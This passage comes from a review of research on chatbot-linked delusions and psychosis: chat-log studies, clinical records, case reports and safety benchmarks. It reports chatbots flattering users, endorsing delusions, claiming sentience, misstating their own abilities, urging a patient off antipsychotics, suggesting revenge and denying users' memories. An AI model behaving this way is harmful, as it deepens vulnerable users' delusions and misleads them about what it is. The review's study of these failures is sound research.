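| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
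| User expressed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Moore and colleagues count the first three rows as sycophancy. They use the word loosely, since the code for praise covers any encouragement or reassurance, deserved or not, and therapists also summarise what their clients say. The figures show that these chatbots were extremely affirming, but not how much of the affirmation was unwarranted.

The March 2026 preprint gives conflicting figures for several results. It puts the share of chatbot messages with any sign of sycophancy at more than 80 per cent in one place and more than 70 per cent in another. Moore and colleagues give more than 70 per cent in their summary of the version later published at a conference. The preprint also gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence after users' violent messages, 17 per cent and a third. The later summary gives 33.3 per cent for encouragement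 and 16.7 per cent for discouragement, so the preprint's 17 per cent is probably the figure for discouragement. The preprint's counts of users who expressed romantic interest, 19 and 15, may both be right, because 15 users did so in at least five messages.

Even the corrected figure for violence is uncertain. Two researchers read every user message that the judge had flagged as violent and kept 82 of 133, but they did not check all the chatbots' replies in the same way. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of the judge's ten flags for encouraging violence. Only two users sent five or more violent messages, so the percentage mostly reflects a handful of conversations. The logs do contain clear examples, including one in which a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect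 her first and then take revenge.

The study has no comparison group, which is a bigger problem for any claim about cause. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions and did not collect logs from heavy users who came to no harm. The 65 per cent in the table would be unremarkable if chatbots praised those unharmed users in 60 per cent of messages, but praise would be a strong candidate for a cause if the figure were 20 per cent. The researchers warn that their codes describe what happened to the users studied and cannot separate delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

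### Romance and long conversations

In the logs, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Messages in which the chatbot claimed sentience, overstated its abilities or attributed grand significance to the user were also associated with longer conversations.

For each code, the researchers fitted this equation:

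log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Raising e to the power of β₁ gives the ratio of the conversation length remaining after messages with the code to the length remaining after messages without it. A ratio of 2 means that twice as many messages follow a message with the code.

The equation holds constant the fraction of the conversation completed, so comparing the messages that remain is nearly the same as comparing the total lengths of the conversations. Halfway through, a conversation of 40 messages has 20 left and one of 400 has 200 left. The ratio would be just as high if people only declared their love after talking for hours, so the equation cannot show that romance kept them talking.

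Differences between users could also produce the association. A lonely user may both have longer conversations and fall in love with the chatbot, and the regression does not account for such differences. Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. Their conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations" is stronger than the regression supports.

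### 185 reports to a support group

More people are willing to fill in a form than to share years of private messages. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (September 2026) examines 185 accounts that the Human Line Project collected between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95, and other people, mostly relatives and partners, wrote 90. Some of the same people may have given their chat logs to Moore and colleagues, so the two studies may not be independent.

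Clinicians coded the accounts in pairs, and a third clinician settled any disagreements. They found delusions in 102 accounts (55.1 per cent). Fifty of those accounts also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. In the other 52, the chatbot may have done the same without the writer mentioning it. Before the third clinician settled disagreements, the pairs agreed only moderately about both delusions and validation, with a kappa of 0.52 for each.

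The coders found anxiety in only 21 of the 185 accounts, which seems low for people reporting harm to their mental health and is probably an undercount for the same reason. The coding scheme has no category for confusion, self-doubt or derealisation, the kinds of distress that self-contradiction seems most likely to cause.

The picture changes a good deal with who is writing.

| What the account described | Affected users (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
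|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Anxiety | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Depression | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Relatives described more severe illness than affected users did. People often cannot recognise their own delusions, and relatives may be most likely to write about the worst cases. The relatives' form also included direct questions about whether the person had withdrawn from others and whether they had said that the AI was alive or conscious, which may have raised both counts. Users reported more about things relatives rarely see, such as the chatbot's replies and the users' own low mood. A study of relatives alone would have found sicker users and less involvement by the chatbot.

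Overall, a previous psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 32.4 per cent of accounts, but the relatives' form did not ask about one. Among people writing about themselves, 54.7 per cent had a previous psychiatric diagnosis, and 8.4 per cent had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Many of these users were therefore already vulnerable, although most had no known history of psychosis.

Only 86 accounts gave a date for when the harm began, mostly between April and September 2025. The researchers note that the flattering GPT-4o update and memory across chats both arrived in April. The update lasted only a few days, so it cannot explain six months of cases by itself, but ordinary GPT-4o and the new memory remained afterward.

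The survey's timing would also have produced a peak in mid-2025. It opened in August, when such cases were in the news, and closed at the start of February. People harmed in 2023 may never have connected their trouble with a chatbot or heard of the survey, and anyone harmed in January 2026 had only weeks to report it. The dates are consistent with GPT-4o having had an effect, but they are weak evidence that it did.

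### Patient records in Denmark and Tennessee

Hospital records can show cases among people who would never contact a support group, but only if a clinician noted their chatbot use. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The words appeared in notes on 126 patients. Two assessors judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The most common possible harms were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5).

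Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes describing possible harm became more frequent over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of this increase to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also believes the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, since nobody systematically asked the patients about chatbots, but for the same reason the records cannot show how many cases were missed.

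The American study is larger and has comparison groups. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

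Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 per cent of patients with delusions about AI and 18 per cent of the ordinary users. Both differences were statistically significant. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable to harmful chatbot use early in a psychotic illness.

A first psychotic episode may not be a person's first mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode did too, though some of that medication may have been for the episode itself. The researchers also sorted the cases by the role the chatbot seemed to play. They classed it as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, as the object of the delusion in six, and as a catalyst of new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. One case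 fitted no category.

No case fell into the remaining category, "coauthor", in which the user and chatbot build a harmful story together. This is odd, because such stories are very common in the chat logs. Clinicians probably see few transcripts and write short notes, so a chatbot that helped develop a delusion may look in the record like one that only endorsed it.

The high share of first episodes may have other causes. Clinicians may ask more questions about daily life when a patient first becomes psychotic than when a familiar patient relapses. The 28 patients were younger than those with delusions about AI (median age 27.5 versus 36.5), and psychosis often begins in young adulthood. The groups are also small, and the 18 per cent among ordinary users represents three people.

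### Two patients with several possible causes

Case reports describe single patients in enough detail to show other possible causes of their distress. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an English emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. It began after he took about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms at an event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it.

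He had also been talking at length to GPT-4o and gave the doctors a transcript. The chatbot told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and praised him for checking in. Some of its advice was sensible, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he reported insomnia, it told him that he was "just glowing from the inside out". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

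The doctors detained him, treated him with olanzapine and sleeping tablets, and banned ChatGPT as part of his care plan. He improved over two weeks. It is unclear which change helped him recover, because the drugs he had taken earlier had worn off and his sleep, medication and chatbot use all changed at about the same time. Shah and Morrin consider the earlier drugs the likelier cause of the episode. That seems right because the transcript begins after he took them. But the chatbot may still have prolonged the episode by helping to put him off treatment. The man later gave the same prompt to a different model, and its reply included a suggestion to see a doctor.

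*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the second patient, a 13-year-old girl. After a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, she arrived at hospital with a racing heart and a slight fever. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months. It had told her that a crush returned her feelings, and its answers to questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

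Doctors found no underlying physical disease, but she probably had a viral infection and had been drinking caffeinated energy drinks. She also had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, relatives with mood disorders, and pressure at school. Her manic symptoms resolved within three weeks of treatment. About two months after her arrival at hospital, she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

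That diagnosis makes it more likely that she would have become manic at some point anyway. The chatbot could still have affected when it happened and what she believed. She recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it, "like a replacement friend", and lost sleep can trigger mania. The infection, the caffeine and the late nights could all have contributed, and no later test can separate their effects.

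Several other published cases are similarly complicated by prior illness, drug use or sleep loss, according to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026). The paper also includes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after getting wrong information from a chatbot, and became paranoid when the bromide poisoned him. The chatbot's part in this case is comparatively clear, but it involved neither sycophancy towards a delusion nor a reversal.

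The review refers to 35 "clinical cases", but these are publications, including opinion pieces and other reviews. Its table of cases includes both the chat-log study and the Danish records, so anyone who adds the 35 to the other counts in this literature will count some people twice.

### What OpenAI's 0.07 per cent means

The most widely quoted estimate of how common these problems are comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a passage quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI estimates that around 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*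 reports that OpenAI called its figures rough and said that its risk categories overlap.

The estimate of 0.07 per cent counts signs of psychosis or mania in conversations, whatever caused them. It would include a man with bipolar disorder who becomes manic and writes to ChatGPT all night, even if every reply urged him to see his doctor. If a chatbot's contradictions left a woman anxious and doubting her memory, but with no signs of psychosis or mania, she would not be counted. To estimate harm from this figure, one would also need to know how many of the same people would have shown these signs without ChatGPT.

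Rare conditions are also hard to detect accurately. If a system wrongly flagged only one in every 2,000 unaffected users, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users, which would be most of the 560,000. This error rate is hypothetical, and OpenAI's may be higher or lower. Converting the weekly figure into a yearly one would also require knowing how often the same people reappear.

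Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate of 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, but the two differ fivefold and measure different things. Bergson's figure is the share of mental health patients at a single centre whose notes, over more than three years, described psychosis that a chatbot had worsened. OpenAI's is the share of users worldwide with possible signs in one week. The Danish figure, 38 of 53,974 patients, also comes to 0.07 per cent, but only by coincidence, since it covers every kind of suspected harm over almost three years.

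### Why the studies cannot count reversals

None of these studies published a category for self-contradiction or reversal. The nearest code in the chat-log study is for messages in which the chatbot misstates its own abilities or limits. If a chatbot claimed to have read a user's files and later denied it, the false statement might receive this code, but no code would record the contradiction. Another code covers dismissing counter-evidence, which applies when a chatbot maintains a claim rather than reversing it.

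The method would also miss many reversals even if it had a code for them, because the judge read each message with only the three before it. If it had labelled the surveyor's conversation, it would not have had the praise to compare with the retraction, which came forty messages later.

When a user regenerates a reply or edits an earlier message, ChatGPT keeps both versions as separate branches. When preparing the logs, Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch to analyse, so their data also omit any contradiction a user saw after regenerating an answer and getting the opposite one.

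The logs contain at least one complaint about self-contradiction, which Moore and colleagues present as an example of a labelling error. The user tells the chatbot that it sometimes claims to have access to everything and sometimes denies it, and adds, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." The judge and one of the three human raters labelled this message as an expression of friendship. The message suggests confusion and lost trust, but a single message cannot show how long either lasted.

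Some participants also worried that the chatbot might not be the same from one session to the next. They devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot's memory and check its identity, and one used a special greeting as a kind of password. Chatbots do change between sessions, so the worry had some basis, but many of these users also believed that the chatbot was conscious and that the company might erase it. An inconsistent answer could alarm such a user far more than someone who thinks of the chatbot as a program.

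Of the support group's 185 accounts, 59 have a code for beliefs that the chatbot validated and three have a code for beliefs that it challenged. An account of a chatbot that endorsed a theory for a month and then retracted it could have both codes. But neither code records the order of events or whether the chatbot was withdrawing its own claim. The low count for challenges may mean that these chatbots rarely disagreed, or that people who report harm seldom mention the times they did.

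Patient records are even less informative on this point. The Danish researchers sorted cases by type of illness. The Vanderbilt study excluded anyone without a psychotic disorder, so it could not have included someone who became anxious after contradictory answers but was not psychotic. The lack of reversals in these studies is therefore not evidence that reversals are rare or harmless.

### Which came first, and who is missing

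The best evidence that chatbots contributed to harm comes from cases that link a particular reply to something the user then did. The man who refused olanzapine, for example, gave the chatbot's advice as a reason. He might have refused the drug anyway, but his account is stronger evidence than a high rate of praise in a chatbot's replies.

Other cases show illness leading to heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already in treatment for a first episode of psychosis when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. According to the summary by Abesadze and colleagues, the chatbot then supported his fear that all medicines were poisons and encouraged him not to take his. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him reconnect with other people. His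 illness probably increased his chatbot use, which then interfered with his treatment, so a study that looked for only one direction of cause would miss part of what happened.

Working out the order of events usually requires both a chat log and a medical history. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study by the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their treatment records. None of the published collections allow this comparison, because Moore and colleagues had no formal diagnoses for the people whose logs they studied, and the hospital studies that recorded diagnoses had no logs.

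Selection bias affects all these collections. People sent accounts to the Human Line Project because they already believed that a chatbot had done harm. If nearly everyone who writes to such a group has both a mental health problem and a history of heavy chatbot use, the two will appear together in its files even if they are unrelated in the wider population. Patient records avoid this problem but include only people ill enough to need care, and only if someone noted their chatbot use.

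People whom chatbots helped are also likely to be missing from the support group's reports, since few of them would write to it about harm. The Danish records could include both groups. In them, 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness, compared with 38 whom chatbots might have harmed. Moore and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so part of the benefit may have come simply from receiving attention, and a chatbot built for therapy may behave differently from ChatGPT.

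*Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* reports what Korean psychiatrists had seen in their own patients. The psychiatrists tended to describe limited use as helpful and to link intensive use with worsening symptoms and disrupted treatment. The amount of use may affect patients, or sicker patients may use chatbots more. One psychiatrist described a patient who wrote out a painful situation for ChatGPT and asked it to help organise the feelings rather than offer comfort. The patient put into words emotions that had been hard to process, and the psychiatrist reported that the symptoms improved.

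## Testing how models behave as conversations grow longer

Chat logs and patient records show what particular chatbots wrote to people who came to harm, but researchers need tests to find out what a newer model would have written, or whether the same model would have done better with less of the conversation in its context. Most of these tests measure agreement with delusions. Few score self-contradiction, although several produce examples of it.

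### Three ways to build a test

In the simplest design, researchers write the user's messages in advance and send them to every model in the same order, so each model faces the same pressure. The surveyor's messages might describe his method, then report that a geologist has dismissed it, then ask whether the geologist is jealous. But the messages don't adapt to the model's replies. If a model answers the first message by naming a textbook that describes the method, the second message won't mention the textbook.

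Other researchers have a second language model play the user. They give it a description of the surveyor and his aims, and it writes the next message after reading each reply, so it can argue back when the tested model disagrees. The researchers control the character and the opening, but the rest of the conversation depends partly on the tested model's replies and so differs from model to model. Nobody knows how closely the simulated surveyor resembles a real one.

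In a replay test, researchers cut a recorded conversation just after one of the user's messages and ask the tested model for the next reply. The model receives the recorded chatbot's earlier replies as if they were its own. Researchers can therefore control the whole history and vary how much of it the model sees.

Replay leaves out the user's reaction to the new model. Suppose the surveyor's chatbot praised his method, and he answered that he would write to a university. Given only his first message, a new model might reply that the method is standard. In the recording he still announces the letter, because he is answering the praise, so the test cannot show whether the correction would have relieved him, angered him or sent him to another chatbot. If the new model corrects him at the next cut, it has to withdraw praise that the original chatbot gave, so a good score on replay can require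 a reversal.

### Early benchmarks

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench (2025) tests chatbots in 30 simulated conversations of 20 exchanges each. The model Kimi K2 plays the user, whom *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025) describes as a curious, overeager "seeker" who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. GPT-5 grades each of the chatbot's replies for nine behaviours, including pushback, sycophancy and delusion reinforcement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the first results.

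*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Au Yeung and colleagues, tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. The scenarios follow a proposed course of illness in four phases. In turns 4 to 6, the user voices the first delusional ideas and looks for validation. In turns 7 to 9, the beliefs harden and the chatbot becomes the user's only confidant. Many of the models confirmed the delusions. The fixed schedule makes the models easy to compare, but real conversations don't follow one.

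Weilnhammer and colleagues (2026) instead varied the user in a simulated audit of chatbots in mental health conversations. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk in the audit tended to build up over the conversation and that patterns of harm differed with users' vulnerabilities. If so, a benchmark that simulates only one type of user could rank models wrongly for other types.

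### The chat window and developer access

Nearly all such tests use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text directly to the model. Ordinary users type into a chat window, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues took 14 of the Spiral-Bench openings and ran each one with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in the ChatGPT window, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. For the ChatGPT window, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

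Two people and GPT-5 graded each reply for four positive behaviours, such as pushback, and four negative ones, such as escalation. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so researchers cannot correct API results by assuming the chat window is always safer.

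In the window, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models referred the user to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth exchange and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. Averages don't show this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone whose condition is getting worse.

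The API results for GPT-5 also changed over time. In August 2025, the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October, under the same name, it showed far more positive than negative. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates, so the difference probably came from a change to GPT-5 rather than to the test.

### One history given to five models

Nicholls and colleagues used replay to study the effect of conversation history. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with GPT-5 of 116 turns, or roughly 22,000 words. Lee came to believe that he lived in a simulation and could edit reality. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and started a log of evidence with him.

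The researchers then gave five models none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all of it, followed by a test message. Lee might ask about stopping his psychiatric medication or cutting off his family. The researchers used 12 test messages at every length and four more with the full history only, which produced 200 replies. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on ten behaviours without knowing which model had written it. Four of these behaviours make up a risk score and four a safety score.

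| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

More conversation history made GPT-4o and Gemini riskier. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. The same history made the two safest models more cautious. GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's ideas as philosophy or metaphor when given a single message, but after 50 turns it treated him as a man in trouble and refused to help him test the simulation.

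Some of these changes amount to self-contradiction. GPT-4o replied that it had no emotions or consciousness when given no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when given the full history. Gemini first denied that it could put thoughts into Lee's head and later confirmed that it could. A real user who opened a new conversation to check what the chatbot had told him might get this kind of conflicting answer.

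The raters scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and praise was not closely tied to risk. Several of the most dangerous replies contained no praise but took the simulation for granted and continued from there. A test for flattery alone would miss these replies.

The study used one conversation history and, in most cases, collected one reply from each model to each message. The later turns in that history were also more disturbing than the earlier ones, so length and content changed together.

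### DelusionEval

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed real conversations, taken from the donated logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions. They tested 16 behaviours in five groups:

- Sycophancy: praising or encouraging the user, summarising what the user said, giving the user or their ideas grand significance, dismissing counter-evidence, and reporting that other people admire the user.
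- Delusion: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, misstating its own abilities, and introducing metaphysical themes.
- Relationship: expressing friendship, expressing romantic interest, and claiming a unique connection.
- Facilitating harm: helping with violence or with self-harm.
- Discouraging harm: discouraging violence or self-harm.

A program picked out passages of up to 20 messages in which one of these behaviours was common, and eight researchers then checked them by hand. They kept up to 50 passages for each behaviour, and 589 different passages overall. Some passages are used for more than one behaviour, so there are 677 test histories, containing 12,591 messages in total.

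At each user message, the tested model receives the recorded conversation up to that point and writes one reply. GPT-5.1 judges the reply on the same scale as in the earlier chat-log study, and a score at or above the behaviour's cutoff counts as 1 and a lower score as 0. The model's overall score for behaviour *a* is

S_a = (Σ_h Σ_u s_{a,h,u}) ÷ (Σ_h U_h)

where *s* is the 0 or 1 for user message *u* in history *h*, and U_h is the number of replies scored in that history. If a model endorses a delusion in 4 of 10 replies in one history and 4 of 5 in another, it scores 8 ÷ 15, or 53 per cent. Averaging the two histories' rates would give 60 per cent, so the formula gives longer histories more weight.

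The table shows four of the 16 behaviours for some of the models. A high figure is desirable only in the last column.

| Model | Praised or encouraged the user | Endorsed a delusion | Misstated its abilities | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 97.9% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 36.7% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 11.9% | 18.0% | 52.3% |
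| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 12.3% | 19.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% | 47.7% | 44.6% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79.4% | 61.9% | 59.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 32.1% | 36.9% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6% | 62.3% | 66.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 5.7% |

Every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots, partly because the researchers chose passages where the original replies were bad. New replies to such passages will usually look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies whose model was identified, but when rerun, its rate was 36.7 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent for the originals. Memory or hidden instructions in the chat service may also have made the originals worse. The GPT-4o rerun is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models, and GPT-5.4 still does far better than it.

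Newer and larger models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed more delusions than its predecessor, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed friendship or romantic interest more often than the smaller Haiku. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions but also rarely discouraged self-harm. As in the chat-log study, some of the praise was deserved. For example, one reply with a top score for praise congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety.

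The 18 users contributed between 3 and 99 passages each. Leaving out any one user did not reverse the main comparisons between models, but all 18 had reported harm, and the test does not show how models behave in ordinary conversations.

### What extra context changes

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation that came before each passage. With 350 added messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 per cent of replies, compared with 30.0 per cent without them. This is worrying, but the two figures come from partly different conversations, because the 350-message test included only passages with at least that many earlier messages. The self-harm passages also came from just six users.

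A longer history usually contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To separate this from length, the researchers fitted an equation for each group of behaviours:

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁ × (added messages ÷ 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier chatbot messages with the behaviour ÷ 0.1) + error

Here β₁ is the change in how common a behaviour is for every 100 added messages, holding constant how common it was earlier. Delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviours by about 6, while replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4. There was no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. Mehta and colleagues had found that chatbots' own earlier statements did the most to sustain delusional talk, and this analysis suggests that something else in a long history also matters. It may not be length itself, because the added messages also contain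 more of the user's beliefs.

The results for GPT-5.4 seem to conflict with those for GPT-5.2, which became safer with more history, but the two tests start from different points. Nicholls and colleagues compared a single message with a long and increasingly alarming conversation, so the added history revealed the danger. In DelusionEval, the model could usually see part of the conversation already, and the extra messages came from earlier in it. A model may need some history to notice that a user is unwell, but then become less safe as the history grows. There is weak evidence of this in Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns and fell to 2.47 after 116.

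### Testing whether a companion denies a user's memories

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few tests that covers something close to a harmful reversal. It divides the risks of AI companions into 13 categories and 135 specific behaviours. One behaviour in the manipulation category is denying, contradicting or reframing a user's accurate memories, perceptions or feelings so that the user doubts their own judgement.

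For each test, GPT-4o writes a profile of a user, a companion to suit that user, and a two-sentence scenario. In a memory test, the user might remind the companion of a promise. A second model plays the user and is told which behaviour to try to provoke. The tested model plays the companion and is given only its character and the dialogue so far. A judge then reads the whole dialogue and marks it unsafe if the companion showed the behaviour even once.

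The word "accurate" is a problem when the promise dates from before the dialogue, because the promise then exists only in the scenario, which the companion never sees. The companion's instructions also tell it to treat the dialogue as the complete record of what has happened, so an honest reply that no such promise was made could look like gaslighting. The test is much sounder when the companion denies something it wrote a few messages earlier. CompanionSafe also reports its results by category, and its manipulation category includes guilt-tripping and pressure to spend money, so that score does not measure memory denial alone.

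Liao and colleagues found that, across ten models and all 13 categories, 9.8 per cent of one-exchange dialogues were unsafe, compared with 28.1 per cent of seven-exchange dialogues. But longer dialogues give a model more chances to fail, so this rise does not show that each reply became riskier. If every reply had an independent 9.8 per cent chance of being unsafe, about 51 per cent of the seven-exchange dialogues would have been unsafe. The figures imply that roughly 6 per cent of these dialogues first became unsafe at each of the second and third exchanges, and only about 2 per cent at each of the last two.

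The test includes several models from 2026. With seven exchanges, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.4 per cent of dialogues and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.1 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for the older GPT-4o mini. But Luna failed in 27 per cent of the tests on infidelity, in which a companion might profess love for someone else. So a model can fail rarely overall and still have a serious weakness in how it handles a relationship.

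### Errors by judges and simulated users

DelusionEval's main text repeats the chat-log study's kappa of .566, but that figure is for a Gemini judge. The appendix gives a kappa of .509 for GPT-5.1 on these 16 behaviours. Humans also disagree with each other, and the two graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.41 on individual behaviours.

False alarms distort results most for the safest models. When the judge used by Mehta and colleagues flagged a chatbot message as delusional, human raters agreed 75 per cent of the time, and the judge found 82 per cent of the messages the raters considered delusional. That is accurate enough for logs full of delusions. But if a judge wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless replies, a model that endorsed a delusion in 1 per cent of its replies would appear to do so in about 6 per cent.

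Liao and colleagues report a much higher kappa of .95 for their judge, probably because it looks for one precisely described behaviour in a whole dialogue. Reading the whole dialogue also helps because, as *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out, each reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows that the user is becoming psychotic.

The choice of simulated user can matter more than the choice of judge. On a sample of 130 CompanionSafe settings, three models failed in 5.1 per cent of dialogues when GPT-4o mini played the user and in 18.7 per cent when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. GPT-5.6 Luna did better than Gemini when Gemini played the user, and very slightly worse than Gemini when Luna did. Liao and colleagues chose the simulated user that provoked the most failures. This is sensible for a stress test, but the resulting rates do not estimate how often real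 users encounter failures.

Simulated users can also behave unrealistically. In one conversation run by Kirgis and colleagues, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then rode in an ambulance and arrived at hospital, apparently while still sending messages. GPT-5 responded encouragingly throughout.

### Attempts to make models safer

*AI Psychosis* (2026) tested a remedy that estimates how delusional the user's current language is and adjusts the reply accordingly. The remedy substantially reduced the build-up of delusional language over the conversation. Moore and colleagues note that Andrew Aquilina and colleagues have also used simulated delusional conversations to measure how well several interventions reduce delusional replies.

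The timing of a safety instruction may also matter. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic reminders to stay grounded, a single safety instruction and no intervention. They ran nine simulated users through 12 turns in each condition. The design is sensible, but nine conversations per condition can reveal only large differences.

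More reasoning before each reply did not clearly help in DelusionEval. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies fell by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. A large Qwen model's reasoning excused a bad reply. The model wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but that it was "alive" within the story, then told the user it loved them.

Liao and colleagues trained a separate model, CompanionGuard, to detect unsafe replies. It was better than existing detectors at recognising manipulation and control, but it wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the safe examples in the test. They did not measure what happens when a service acts on its flags. If a service replaced every flagged reply with a warning, users would often see a friendly companion turn cold for no reason they could understand.

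### When a good score could mean a distressing reply

None of these remedies can avoid reversals altogether, because a chatbot that has encouraged a delusion has to change course at some point. Nicholls and colleagues warn that a user may experience an abrupt change as gaslighting or abandonment. Their safety score credits a model for challenging the delusion, showing concern, calming the user and suggesting help, but not for how it deals with its earlier statements.

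GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 therefore scored almost the same, although they handled the change differently. GPT-5.2 sometimes recast the earlier conversation as metaphor, which Lee could fairly have disputed. Claude usually stopped, admitted that it had strengthened his beliefs and explained why it was changing its position. The researchers suspect that users would find Claude's approach easier to accept, but the study included no real users.

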